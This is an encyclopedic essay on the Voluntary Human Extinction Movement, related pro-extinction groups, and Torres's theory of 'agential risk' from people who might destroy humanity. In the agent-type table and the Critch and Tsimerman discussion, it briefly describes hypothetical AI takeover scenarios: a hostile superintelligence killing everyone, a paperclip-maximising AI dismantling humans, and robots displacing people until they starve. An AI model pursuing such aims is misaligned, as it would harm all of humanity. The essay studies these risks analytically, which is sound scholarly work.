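# The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement and the risk from people who want humanity to end

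## What the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement believes and rejects

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, or VHEMT (pronounced "vehement"), is a loose network of people who ask everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over a century or so and the rest of the living world recovers. Les U. Knight, a substitute schoolteacher in Portland, Oregon, gave the movement its name and started its newsletter in 1991. Its slogan is "May we live long and die out". The philosopher Émile P. Torres mentioned VHEMT in a 2016 paper on people who might destroy the world, but described it as a group that rejects violence.

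### Knight and his newsletter

Knight came to the idea through the population activism of the 1970s. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) had predicted mass famine within two decades, and Knight, then a student, joined Zero Population Growth, an American group with the slogan "Stop at two". He came to think that two was too many, because parents go on living alongside their children. He told Saracino (2019), in *To breed or not to breed. Making kin toward climate justice*, that couples who stopped at two were doubling their impact while believing they had only replaced themselves. At 25 he had a vasectomy. He later wrote in The Guardian, in a passage that The Blaze quotes, that a medical school gave him a discount because he was a student doctor's first attempt.

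He printed the first issue of VHEMT's newsletter, *These EXIT Times*, in January 1991 and put up a website in 1996. By 2021 volunteers had translated the site's home page, *The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement*, into 31 languages besides English, including seven invented ones such as Esperanto and Volapük.

Newspapers call Knight the founder, but he declines the title. "I just gave it a name," he told Grist (2010). In a 2011 interview, Vice's *This Guy Wants You Dead*, he said he named the movement in the late 1980s but that it began with the human race. This claim is partly a joke, but it also determines whom he counts as a member. He includes anyone who agrees with the movement, so he can speak of millions of members.

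The few hard numbers are much smaller. Daniel Metz of Willamette University put the mailing list at just under 400 subscribers in 1995, and Fox News reported 230 in 2001. Neither figure measures the movement well. VHEMT keeps no membership list, and the drop may only mean that readers had moved to the website, which was five years old by then. Still, nothing suggests a sizeable organisation. Knight told Grist that he had never heard of volunteers meeting in person and did not want to do so himself.

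Not everyone in the movement wants extinction. Knight distinguishes "volunteers", who do, from "supporters", who want births to stop only until the population has shrunk to a sustainable size, perhaps a million. One member, an electrician in Sussex, told a Scottish newspaper in 2005 that the word "extinction" made them sound like an extreme suicide group.

Knight, now in his late seventies, still gives interviews. The New York Times profiled him in November 2022, as world population reached eight billion, and Willamette Week's *Portland Man Atop Voluntary Human Extinction Group Explains His Philosophy* (2022) repeated the Times's description of VHEMT as "less a movement than a loose consortium". He appeared for an hour on Louise Perry's podcast on 17 May 2026, according to Play Podcasts' listing, *Maiden Mother Matriarch with Louise Perry*. Perry presented him as an heir to Ehrlich in *The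 man who wants humans to go extinct*.

### The case for dying out

Knight has never set out his argument formally, but it comes down to three claims and a conclusion:

- Human numbers are driving other species to extinction.
- Reform would not last. People might live more lightly, or become fewer, but they could always relapse.
- Other species matter as much as humans do, or more.
- So everyone should stop having children.

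In *Don't Save the Humans*, a 2008 interview with Sylwester, Knight said that humans are causing extinctions at a rate unseen for 65 million years, and that the end of this one species would spare millions of others. He often adds that there is too little food and water for everyone. A 1998 article in The Economist dismissed this argument about scarcity as "Malthusian bosh", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population outgrows the food supply. The criticism has some force because, as Perry points out, the famines that Ehrlich predicted did not happen. Knight answered in the interview with Saracino that corruption, exploitation and crop failures do cause hunger, but that someone who is never born will never go hungry. That reasoning applies to any misfortune, so it proves little about whether food is scarce.

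This objection doesn't refute the claim about other species, because feeding eight billion people can still mean clearing forest. A better objection is that damage depends on how people live as well as on how many there are. VHEMT's *Articles*, an archive of press coverage with Knight's comments in brackets, includes his own remark that the average Ethiopian uses one 310th of the energy that the average American does. With a gap that large, changing how the heavier consumers live might prevent much of the damage.

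Knight replies that such changes are necessary but not enough. "It's hard to tread lightly with 16 billion feet," he told Saracino, adding that if any humans remained, the risk of ending up back where we are would be too great. He therefore argues for no people rather than fewer. Many sympathisers disagree with him on this point, including VHEMT's own supporters and the journalist Alan Weisman, who spoke to Knight for his book *The World Without Us* and proposed one child per family instead. Another journalist, Sheldon Richman, objected that people are active agents who can change their behaviour.

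Knight's position is somewhat odd here, because people who could all agree to stop having children could presumably agree to keep their numbers low. Probably the best answer comes from The Economist's scornful article. In the extract that VHEMT reprints, the writer observes that people need to decide only once to die out. By contrast, every new generation would have to renew a decision to stay few. That makes extinction the safer outcome for other species, but it does not show that a relapse is likely. To argue that it is, Knight relies on his reading of history, in which hardly any society has lived sustainably.

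Even a permanent gain for wildlife would justify the end of humanity only if wildlife matters a great deal, and Knight thinks it does. He told Jarvis (1994), in *Live long and die out*, that Shakespeare's plays and Einstein's work "can't hold a candle to a tiger". In the same interview he said that species matter less the higher they stand in the food chain, which is hard to reconcile with his example, since tigers are top predators. In a 2011 profile of the movement in *Psychoanalysis, Culture & Society*, the psychologist James Ormrod wrote that Knight arguably abandons deep ecology, the view that nature has value apart from its use to people, for "straightforward misanthropy".

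Knight had denied this from the start. In VHEMT's first issue he drew a path of seven stages of awareness and put the misanthrope at stage four, "hopeless anger", where famines and epidemics begin to look acceptable. He wanted readers to grow out of it. He also wrote approvingly of volunteers who give blood or work to reduce infant mortality. It is hard to find hatred of people in this. Ormrod also complains that Knight argues humans should go for the sake of other life, yet promotes the plan by its benefits to humans, promising the last of them plenty of everything. That complaint is harder for Knight to answer. Others reject outright how he weighs human life against other life. A spokesman for the Catholic archdiocese of New York told Fox News in 2001 that the human race is part of God's plan of creation, a disagreement that evidence about lost species would not settle.

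Many critics doubt that people will ever stop having children, because the desire for them is too strong. Knight accepts that the sex drive is natural but attributes the wish for children to "cultural conditioning", and suggested to Jarvis that people might channel it into gardening, a pet or caring for old people. His own press archive contains some evidence against this view. Mary Brune, whose husband campaigned for rainforests, told the San Francisco Chronicle in 2005 that she understood the argument but still felt a "primal need" to have a child. Juliet Waters, a former adherent, wrote in 2001 about becoming a single mother. In a bracketed comment, Knight advised other members to get sterilised while still sane.

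Two anecdotes cannot separate biology from upbringing. But the distinction may not help Knight much, since he conceded to Saracino that the conditioning is so strong "it may as well be biological", though he said people can override it if they think hard enough. He has always put the chances of universal agreement at "slim and none" and counts each person who decides against a child as a success. Strictly, he does not need everyone to agree, because a birth rate that stayed below replacement would eventually end the species, as Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*.

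### War, disease and suicide

Knight rejected forced extinction in the newsletter's first issue, though somebody might conclude that people who will not volunteer should have no choice. Under the heading "Legal & moral disclaimer", he wrote that the newsletter had never supported involuntary extinction or the extermination of the human race, and that anyone who advocated or attempted either had no connection with it.

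The issue went to press in late January 1991, during the Gulf War, and Knight discussed quicker ways of reducing the population in a question-and-answer column. His figures for 1990 were 405,000 births and 145,000 deaths on an average day, a gain of 260,000. A war would therefore have to kill nearly two million people a week to keep the population level, and he thought birth rates tend to rise after wars. He added that "killing people is immoral" and that nobody should ever consider it as a way to improve life on Earth. On AIDS, he wrote that epidemics strengthen a species if enough of its members survive, and that no known disease could kill all of the five billion people then alive. He explained that volunteers do not kill themselves because death comes soon enough and people can do more good alive.

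These answers give practical reasons and a moral one. Only the moral reason would still apply to somebody with a sufficiently lethal weapon, because the practical ones depend on the facts of 1991, including what diseases existed.

Knight also opposes government coercion. He told Sylwester that universal access to contraception has to come before any appeal to stop breeding, because hundreds of millions of couples who want no more children cannot get it.

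The same issue contains a joke that distinguishes his position from more extreme ones. The "Eco Depth Gauge", with the question "How deep is your ecology?", lists nine increasingly extreme statements. Readers go down the list until they disagree with one, then go back up one level. The first is that we should look after the planet as we would any valuable tool. The list moves on to wilderness having a right to exist for its own sake, and then to wildlife having more right to live on Earth than humans do. The seventh statement is VHEMT's position, that the species "should be phased out". The eighth calls for "a painless extermination", and the ninth is that only a horrible illness from outer space would be fair.

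The movement stops one level short of extermination on the gauge. The gauge is satire, but it puts voluntary extinction and mass killing on a single scale, as if they differed only in degree. Outsiders have made the same mistake seriously. Vice once illustrated an interview with Knight using an uncaptioned photograph of a rally by the Church of Euthanasia, a group that promotes suicide.

### Going extinct and being extinct

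Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, from being extinct, the condition that follows. The difference resembles that between dying and being dead, since a person may fear one and not the other. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) defines pro-extinctionists as people who hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. That view concerns the result and leaves open the process. VHEMT welcomes the result but accepts only one process, in which people choose not to have children and those already alive live out their lives. According to Torres, most pro-extinctionists also reject violent means, with rare exceptions such as the Gaia Liberation Front.

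Some philosophers think extinction is bad only if the process is bad, so they would not object if everybody freely stopped having children. Others disagree with the movement because they think the result is a further loss, since it rules out all future people and everything they might have done. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that an individual could innocently choose celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

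Even voluntary extinction may not be painless. Knight imagines the last humans enjoying their final sunsets in something close to the Garden of Eden. But the South African philosopher David Benatar, who also thinks humanity should die out through childlessness, fears the last generation might be so miserable that having a few more children to make the decline more gradual could be justified.

Benatar is the best-known defender of antinatalism, the view that having children is morally wrong. According to Eulogies for Everyone's *The Cradle* (2026), the word took on its current sense only in 2006, fifteen years after Knight's first newsletter. VHEMT also advises against having children, but for a different reason. Benatar objects to birth because of the harm that awaits the child, whereas a volunteer need only believe that more humans harm the biosphere. Knight sometimes argues from harm to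 the child too, and has called procreation today "de facto child abuse". But he rejects efilism, a radical offshoot of antinatalism that regards the end of all sentient life as desirable. Eulogies for Everyone's *The World* (2026) quotes him calling it "more human hubris".

### Who the members were

Knight's disclaimer also stated that the newsletter could take no responsibility for what individual volunteers did. A 1995 survey of members gives some idea of who these volunteers were. The political scientist Richard Ellis reported in *The Dark Side of the Left* (1998) that most of them felt a strong moral obligation to protect the Earth, distrusted politics as a way to do so, and would give up some of their rights for the cause. Members who strongly believed that civilization was heading for collapse were the most likely to hold these views. 36% considered themselves members of Earth First!,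 a radical environmental group known for blockades and for sabotaging logging equipment, or had given it money in the previous five years. The connection lasted at least until 2000, when Knight produced a four-page insert, *These EXIT Times, Special Earth First! Journal Edition*, for the group's journal.

If the respondents came from the mailing list, 36% is fewer than 150 people, and people who subscribe to such a newsletter and fill in a questionnaire are probably keener than the average sympathiser. The overlap shows where Knight found his readers, but not that any of them had sabotaged anything, let alone that they would kill. Their willingness to give up rights is more surprising in a movement that puts free choice first, although giving up one's own rights is different from taking away other people's. The survey is also three decades old and predates the website through which later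 volunteers found the movement.

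## Torres's argument that agents matter as much as weapons

Torres mentioned VHEMT while criticizing research on existential risk. An existential risk is a possible event that would end humanity or permanently and severely reduce its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, and the researchers who adopted it wrote in detail about dangerous technologies but much less about who might use them. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) found only passing references to "psychopaths", "terrorists" and the like, and proposed a new subfield to study such people properly. The IEET (2016), the institute that publishes the journal, announced the paper with the analogy that someone with a gun to their head would want to know about the person holding it as well as the gun.

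Torres calls that person the agent, a word that here covers anything able to choose its own actions, human or not. A tool is any technology an agent could use for its ends. Agential risk is the risk that comes from agents, whether they act on purpose or by mistake, rather than from their tools. Torres uses the term "agent-tool coupling" for the pairing of a willing or careless agent with a sufficiently destructive technology.

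Torres illustrates the argument with two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out a species, but its inhabitants are compassionate and almost never resort to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its population is warlike. Torres thinks it would be wrong to call Y safer because it has fewer weapons. Torres (2016) retold the story in *Who would destroy the world?*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and specified how many people could get the weapons. Almost everyone in World X can get one, but only a quarter of the people in World Y can get the single weapon there.

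The comparison shows that counting weapons is not enough, but it understates the risk in the peaceful world. "Almost never" allows for exceptions, and people of good character can still cause accidents. Torres accepts the point about accidents and suggests that a mistake is the most likely way for world X to end.

### The argument in four steps

1. A tool cannot destroy the world unless an agent uses it.
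2. Some agents would use it. If anyone could end humanity by pressing a "doomsday button", somebody would press it.
3. Tools this destructive are becoming more powerful and easier to get.
4. So the danger is growing, and researchers should study agents as carefully as they study tools.

The first premise is close to true by definition. As Torres puts it, "engineered pandemics require engineers". But it does not cover every existential risk, since an asteroid can hit Earth without anyone causing it. Torres's earlier essay *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (2016) allowed for "one or two exceptions". Posting as philosophytorres on the online forum LessWrong, Torres also agreed that natural disasters and failures of coordination, such as climate change, are not agential.

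Failures of coordination are the more awkward exception, because they involve plenty of agents and tools but nobody who intends the catastrophe. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario in which robots take over the economy, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most people starve. Identifying people who hate humanity would not prevent this, because nobody set out to kill anyone.

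In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) support the second premise with an argument from large numbers. They expect that, among eight billion people, some of them severely ill or traumatised, a few will come to see wiping out the species as a solution to their troubles. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many such people there are, what they can do, or whether they would try to bring extinction about.

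 Nor does wanting everyone dead amount to trying to bring it about.

The third premise is about technology, and its support varies by tool. Gene editing is real and spreading, but self-replicating nanobots, the microscopic machines Torres often mentions, do not exist, and Kallenborn and Ackerman note that some scientists doubt anyone could build them.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the people who would press the button are among those who get the tools, and if defences improve more slowly than weapons. Wider access makes it more likely that such people will get the tools, but they may still lack the skill, money or colleagues to use them.

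Torres also expects the number of willing agents to rise. Climate change and the loss of species could drive some environmentalists to violence, and social upheaval tends to encourage apocalyptic religion. Torres singles out 2076, when the Islamic calendar reaches 1500, because the last turn of an Islamic century, in 1979, coincided with the Iranian revolution and the seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca. All this suggests more unrest and more extremists, but few extremists want everyone dead. The Bulletin article mentions some evidence that the world is becoming less violent on average, though that is not very reassuring if the danger comes from a few unusual people.

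Another objection to studying agents is that, if large numbers guarantee that somebody wants to end the world, researchers could take that for granted and concentrate on the tools. Kallenborn and Ackerman reply that destroying humanity would currently be much harder for one person than for a group. A group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies could justify killing everyone, so the police can look out for those few. But this reply holds only while destruction remains hard. If one person could manage it, the motive might be almost anything and might leave no trace beforehand. Agents therefore become more dangerous as the third premise comes true, but studying their ideologies becomes less useful if it comes fully true.

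### Who could want extinction

Torres argues that an agent must be both suicidal and omnicidal to cause extinction deliberately. Suicidal here means not valuing one's own survival after the catastrophe, and omnicidal means wanting every other human to die. These conditions rule out most states and political terrorists. North Korea's leaders want to hold power, and the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots die for a group they expect to outlive them.

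The conditions do not fit every case neatly. A superintelligent machine would not have to be suicidal, because it could kill every human and keep running. A person who killed everyone else and survived would have caused "stagnation" by Torres's definitions, although the species would end when that person died.

One of Torres's own examples meets neither condition. In discussing James Lee, an environmentalist who took hostages at a Discovery Channel building in 2010, Torres imagines a button that would sterilise everyone on Earth. Someone could press it while hoping to live to a hundred and wishing nobody an early death. Pressing it would create the childless world that VHEMT wants, but by force.

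Far more agents might cause a stagnation risk, Torres's name for an existential risk that humanity survives in a permanently reduced state. They could be suicidal, omnicidal or neither, so long as they are not both. Torres also separates terror, meaning catastrophes that somebody intends, from error. The five types of agent in the paper differ on all of this:

| Type | Intended extinction | Intended stagnation | Error |
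|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A hostile machine kills everyone | Implants keep people in an empty euphoria | A friendly machine makes one enormous mistake |
| Idiosyncratic actors, with private grudges | A school shooter turns on all of humanity | Somebody with a grudge against society wrecks civilization | An attacker causes more damage than planned |
| Ecoterrorists | A pathogen or nanobots kill only humans | Somebody like Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, brings down industrial society | A weapon escapes during preparations |
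| Religious terrorists | No notable group has yet sought both its own death and everyone else's | A cult like Aum Shinrikyo starts a world war | A cult releases a pathogen too early |
| Rogue states | Unlikely, because states want to survive | A dictatorship takes over the world for good | A limited nuclear war causes a nuclear winter |

Torres considered superintelligence the greatest long-term threat and thought idiosyncratic actors were probably the most numerous type of agent. In this scheme, narrow AI, built for limited tasks, is a tool that many kinds of agent could use, while AI at or above the human level is itself an agent. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips might take human bodies apart for their atoms without any hostility toward people. This fits neither terror nor error very well, because the AI would be acting intentionally but not aiming to cause a catastrophe.

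The stagnation column depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Torres includes the worldwide imposition of sharia, which al-Qaeda wants, and a global state run by "dominionist" Christians, who believe that God commands them to control society. Many people would hate to live under either regime, but it is hard to show that either would last forever. Much of the paper's apparent breadth comes from this column, and the list of humans who might want extinction is short.

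### Where VHEMT appears

*Agential Risks* mentions VHEMT once, in its discussion of ecoterrorists. Torres observes that the vast majority of environmentalist movements have been peaceful, and that even groups which think the planet would be better off without humans "reject violence or coercion", giving VHEMT as the example. The next sentence turns to exceptions, beginning with Lee, so a hasty reader might mistake VHEMT for one of them. The paper does not name VHEMT among the likely users of doomsday weapons.

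The mention of coercion matters because a group that objected only to violence might accept the sterilising button, a painless way of making everyone infertile, but a group that rejects coercion could not. Torres does not connect VHEMT or the ecoterrorists with AI in particular. The weapons imagined for the ecoterrorists are pathogens and nanobots that attack only humans and leave the rest of the biosphere largely unharmed.

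Critch and Tsimerman are less careful in how they describe VHEMT. In a scenario where small groups use AI to kill everyone, they name VHEMT as one of the groups that have called for human extinction, but don't mention that it opposes killing. Yet their study excludes extinction through falling birth rates, the only kind VHEMT advocates.

### Five hundred people with a button

Torres's one calculation, in the Bulletin article, concerns accidents. If 500 people in a world of ten billion each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance that nobody presses one in a decade is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The chance that somebody does is therefore about 99%. If only five people had buttons, it would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

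If *n* people each have a probability *p* of pressing the button, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Access to the button determines *n*, and the agents' character determines *p*. Taking the button away from 450 of the 500 people would cut the risk to about 39%, and so would making each of the 500 one tenth as likely to press it. This is probably the clearest support for Torres's claim that agents matter at least as much as technologies.

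The 99% figure depends on the 1%, which nobody has measured. The calculation also treats accidents as independent, but one false alarm might mislead many people at once. If accidents clustered like that, more decades would pass without one, even if the average person were just as careless. The most important assumption is that the button always works. If a press destroyed the world only one time in a thousand, the risk from 500 people would fall to about 0.5% per decade.

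The risk from malice has to be calculated differently, because the chance of pressing the button on purpose is presumably zero for almost everyone and high for a few. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would press it deliberately. A random group of 500 people would have about a 0.05% chance of including such a person, but a billion people would include about a thousand. Wide access is therefore much more dangerous than narrow access, even if hardly anyone wants to use the button. In practice, the 500 would not be a random sample, since people who want a weapon try harder to get one.

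### Guesses about who would have pressed it

Torres's evidence that real people would press a doomsday button consists mostly of individual cases. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Torres argues that if they had hated the whole world and not just their schoolmates, and had owned such a button, they would plausibly have pressed it. But this assumes the hatred of humanity that the case is meant to illustrate. Torres also says that Lee and Kaczynski would "probably" have pressed the button.

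Torres's changing account of Marvin Heemeyer shows how uncertain such judgements are. Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, armoured a bulldozer in 2004, demolished buildings in his town after a zoning dispute and then shot himself. In the February essay, Torres used him to illustrate the mindset of people with "a death wish for humanity". In August, Torres used him as a model of somebody who might destroy civilization without meaning to kill anyone, since some residents said he had tried not to hurt people. Torres also changed position on the Islamic State, listing it in August among groups that had advocated something like omnicide but arguing in December that weapons of total destruction would interfere with its plans for the Middle East.

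In a note to the August paper, Torres anticipates the complaint that these cases are anecdotes. Torres replies that if one person could destroy the world, the statistical outliers are the very people to worry about. This is a good reason to study such cases, even if there are few of them. But it does not show that any particular killer was such a case, and a wrong guess could send investigators after the wrong people.

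### The benevolent world-exploder

In the Bulletin article, Torres added negative utilitarians to the list. Negative utilitarianism is the view that morality aims to minimise suffering, and in its strict form happiness counts for nothing. Torres took the worry from *Negative Utilitarianism* (Smart, 1958), a reply to the philosopher Karl Popper. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Anyone left alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and on this view the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought this plainly wicked, and offered the "benevolent world-exploder" as a reason to reject the theory.

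Torres turns this objection to negative utilitarianism into a warning about the people who accept the theory. But Torres recognises that a negative utilitarian might be harmless until a weapon existed that was very likely to kill everyone, because a failed attempt could leave the survivors suffering more than before. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual outside government that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism as a platform.

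It is also unclear why negative utilitarians should be singled out. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) argues that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, has similar implications. Under that theory, it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if no other option would produce more well-being. Traditional utilitarians can reply that nobody is ever likely to have that choice, and negative utilitarians can say much the same about a painless weapon that kills everyone. The risk depends on whether anyone would act on either theory, which we can't determine from what the theories imply.

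### The later versions

Torres returned to the subject in two papers in 2018. One dealt with agential risks and information hazards, meaning true information that could help somebody do harm if it spread. This is a problem for Torres's own project, since a study that matches motives to suitable weapons could also help people who want to do harm. Torres also turned the doomsday button into a test, in which anyone who would press it counts as an apocalyptic agent. Torres revised the human types to apocalyptic believers, people misled by an ethical theory, ecoterrorists and idiosyncratic actors, and dropped rogue states, which had never fitted the test well.

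The other 2018 paper reviewed cases of people who had expressed a wish to destroy humanity or civilization. This was better evidence than the guesses made in 2016. Harris had written in his journal about wanting to kill mankind, so the argument no longer relied on assuming that his hatred extended to everyone. Such writing can still be boasting or fantasy. Knutsson also pointed out that a list of people who voiced these urges leaves out anyone who kept quiet.

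By 2023 Torres had come to think that agents' motives were only part of what mattered. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorts agents by what they want to achieve: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, starting a global or apocalyptic war, or causing human extinction. An agent may have more than one of these aims, and agents with the same motive may have different aims. Torres also proposed combining this approach with the researcher Luke Kemp's "Agents of Doom", which concerns who would bear most responsibility for a catastrophe.

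The new scheme separates Kaczynski, who wanted civilization to collapse, from people who want everyone dead, although both might call themselves defenders of nature. It cannot separate VHEMT from the Gaia Liberation Front, because both want human extinction and disagree only about the means.

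## People and groups who would accept involuntary extinction

The Gaia Liberation Front (GLF) wants the same outcome as VHEMT but would accept it without anyone's consent. Accounts of anti-human extremism often group both with bombers and doomsday cults, although their aims differ. VHEMT welcomes extinction only if people choose it. Someone else might welcome extinction from any cause, including a plague, but do nothing to bring it about. People who want civilization to collapse usually expect some humans to survive and live more simply. Others try to kill people, whatever they think about the future of the species. One person can fit more than one of these descriptions, and what people write is often a poor guide to what they do.

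### The Gaia Liberation Front

In an interview that survives in online copies, Knight asked a GLF spokesperson called G how the two groups differed. G replied that the GLF supported every voluntary effort but did not rule out "the involuntary route", because the Earth might already be past saving and a halt to births would work too slowly. G supported involuntary sterilisation and would welcome the escape of a new virus that attacked humans. G had no objection to war in principle but thought it inefficient, for much the same reason Knight had given in 1991.

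Knight asked whether involuntary extinction would amount to genocide in practice. G conceded that it might, and said that from the Earth's point of view even the killing of a single race would be "a good start". Knight said he could understand this when he imagined viewing the planet from the Moon, but disagreed when he thought about the death and suffering on the ground. When he asked whether everyone should be allowed to live out their lives, G called that self-indulgent.

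Knight and G agree on most premises. G adds only that time is short, and if so, a peaceful decline lasting a century may not save much. Knight did not dispute that time is short, but appealed to compassion for the people who would die. This is probably the only reply open to someone who shares so much of G's outlook.

The GLF also went beyond welcoming a plague. In *Yet Another Interview with Rev. Korda*, Chris Korda, who led the Church of Euthanasia, told Konrath that the GLF's programme was to release engineered viruses worldwide that would attack only humans, with a second round for the generals and politicians when they came out of their shelters. The second round reads like satire, as does G's explanation for not committing suicide, which was that promoting extinction did more good than staying alive did harm.

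*Church of Euthanasia*, a scholarly profile from the World Religions and Spirituality Project, calls the Gaia Liberation Front (GLF) "amorphous", but it may have been just one person using a pseudonym. No named member, attack or attempt to obtain a pathogen has come to light. The GLF's texts show that somebody was willing to defend involuntary extinction in print, perhaps as a joke.

### The Church of Euthanasia

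Korda, a musician and software developer, founded the Church of Euthanasia in Boston in 1992 with Robert Kimberk. Its slogan, "Save the planet, kill yourself", supposedly came to Korda in a dream about an alien intelligence called the Being. The church has one commandment, "Thou shalt not procreate", and four pillars: suicide, abortion, cannibalism and sodomy. It defines sodomy as any sexual act not intended for procreation, and reserves cannibalism for people who insist on eating meat.

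Most of what the Church of Euthanasia did was street theatre. In 1995 it put up a billboard advertising a suicide assistance hotline, but the telephone company blocked the number. On the day of the 1996 Massachusetts primary, members stood outside a polling place with a 25-foot banner that had a swastika inside the letters "GOP". In an interview in the church's *Snuff It #4*, Korda recalled telling reporters that this was a show of support for the Republican candidate Pat Buchanan.

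Korda told Konrath that, despite its provocations, the Church of Euthanasia supported only voluntary methods, for moral and practical reasons close to Knight's. An editorial in the church's *Snuff It #5* reminded readers that members had signed up for non-procreation and that everything else was "strictly optional". Korda called VHEMT and the GLF "sister organizations" but rejected the GLF's methods. The cartoonist Nina Paley belonged to both the church and VHEMT. The church's goal was milder than VHEMT's, because Korda was not yet convinced that complete extinction was warranted and hoped to restore a balance between humans and other species.

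The rule restrained what members did to other people but had less effect on what Korda felt. Three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the church released a film about them, and Korda reportedly said later that it had felt good "to see Americans dying for a change". Korda also wrote that if humans could not live in a way that supported life, they "must be eliminated". These statements contained little irony, and a reader who took them literally could find encouragement in them for violence.

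The only death anyone has tied to the church was the suicide of a Missouri woman in 2003, allegedly with the help of instructions on its website. A prosecutor threatened manslaughter charges. A rule against coercion did not prevent this serious harm, since people in despair may volunteer. The church had about a hundred "card-carrying" members in the mid-1990s and was inactive by 2015.

### Saboteurs, Kaczynski and James Lee

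Some radical environmentalists welcomed disease without calling for extinction. Reason's *The Designer Plague* gives two examples. A writer in Earth First!'s journal, under the pseudonym Miss Ann Thropy, called AIDS "a necessary solution", and in a Los Angeles Times article, David Graber, a biologist with the National Park Service, played down the importance of human happiness. The article became notorious for Graber's hope that "the right virus" would come along. Both were commenting on events they had no part in. Expressing such an opinion requires no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of whether someone would help a virus spread.

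The Earth Liberation Front committed serious crimes but did not advocate extinction. It had no leaders or membership, and anyone who followed its published guidelines could claim an action in its name. The guidelines called for economic damage to people who profited from harming nature and for "all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human and non-human". According to the SPLC's *Left Wing Earth Liberation Front Advocates Extremist Agenda*, dozens of attacks had caused an estimated $30 million in damage since 1997 and had apparently hurt no one.

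This record needs care because the ELF could disown its worst cases by definition. Under its guidelines, an arsonist who ignored the precautions would not have carried out an ELF action. *Eco-Terrorism* (2006) contrasts the group's claim never to harm people with its destructive methods, and an arsonist cannot be sure that a building is empty. In August 2002 a communiqué threatened that the ELF would "pick up the gun" where necessary, but no campaign of shootings followed. The saboteurs had strong convictions, practical skill and years of practice at breaking the law, yet they did not progress to murder. This counts against the idea that radical environmentalism naturally leads from sabotage to murder.

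Ted Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995. He wanted industrial society to collapse so that people could live freely in small groups, close to wild nature. He accepted that a sudden collapse would kill a great many people, but he needed some to survive, because freedom would have been pointless to him with nobody alive to enjoy it. His essay "Hit Where It Hurts", written from prison and published in Green Anarchy's *Issue # 8* (2002), advised opponents of the "techno-industrial system" on how to fight it. Korda liked his argument about freedom enough to help run a mock campaign, "Unabomber for President", in 1995 and 1996. That kind of association makes it easy to mistake Kaczynski for an extinctionist.

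James Lee's demands were closer to VHEMT's concerns, though there is no sign that he belonged to the movement. In September 2010 he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Maryland, with explosive devices strapped to his body. He demanded that the channel stop "encouraging the birth of any more parasitic human infants" and instead broadcast programmes promoting sterilisation and infertility, according to Discovery Institute's *The IVF Clinic Bomber Was Infected by Anti-Humanism* (2025). (The institute, a conservative think tank, has no connection with the channel.) Police shot him dead, and the hostages survived.

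Lee demanded that television persuade viewers to have fewer children, which is more or less what Knight does in interviews, but Lee threatened to kill people to get his way. Torres's guess that Lee would have pressed a doomsday button may be right, though in fact he endangered a few people for publicity.

### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

None of these people had the means to kill on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, came much closer. It had thousands of followers, great wealth, and members with advanced scientific training, some of whom worked on its weapons. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. The cult's earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto had killed eight.

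These were terrible crimes, but the cult had hoped to do far more harm with its laboratories. It rushed to make the sarin because it expected a police raid, which left the sarin impure, and its members had only a crude way of releasing it. Its attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths. Secrecy probably made the work harder, because the cult's scientists could not ask outsiders for help or test their weapons openly.

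Aum, the best-resourced group in this history, was not trying to end the species either. Asahara prophesied a final war that his followers would survive, and in Torres's scheme such a cult belongs with those who might wreck civilization. The GLF did want extinction but apparently lacked the means to cause it.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The clinic was closed, and its embryos survived. Bartkus believed in efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, dates the ideology to the late 2000s and says that nobody had previously linked it to extremist violence.

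Efilists extend the antinatalist concern about suffering beyond children to every creature that can feel. VHEMT's position relies on people agreeing to stop having children, but no one could carry out the efilist programme entirely by consent, because animals cannot give it. An efilist may still wish for the end of life without thinking anyone should bring it about.

Pro-mortalism holds that it is better for those already alive to cease to exist than to go on living. Writers on the bombing disagree about whether it permits killing. Pozzoli says that pro-mortalists oppose harming others, while Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, describes them as wanting death to come sooner "whether voluntarily or involuntarily". Bartkus called himself a pro-mortalist and used the word interchangeably with "efilist". The Intercept's *What is "Efilism," the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm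 Springs Bomber?* (2025) quotes a manifesto attributed to him, in which he said death should be "preferably peaceful" but also looked forward to "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". By Pozzoli's definition, he was an efilist rather than a pro-mortalist.

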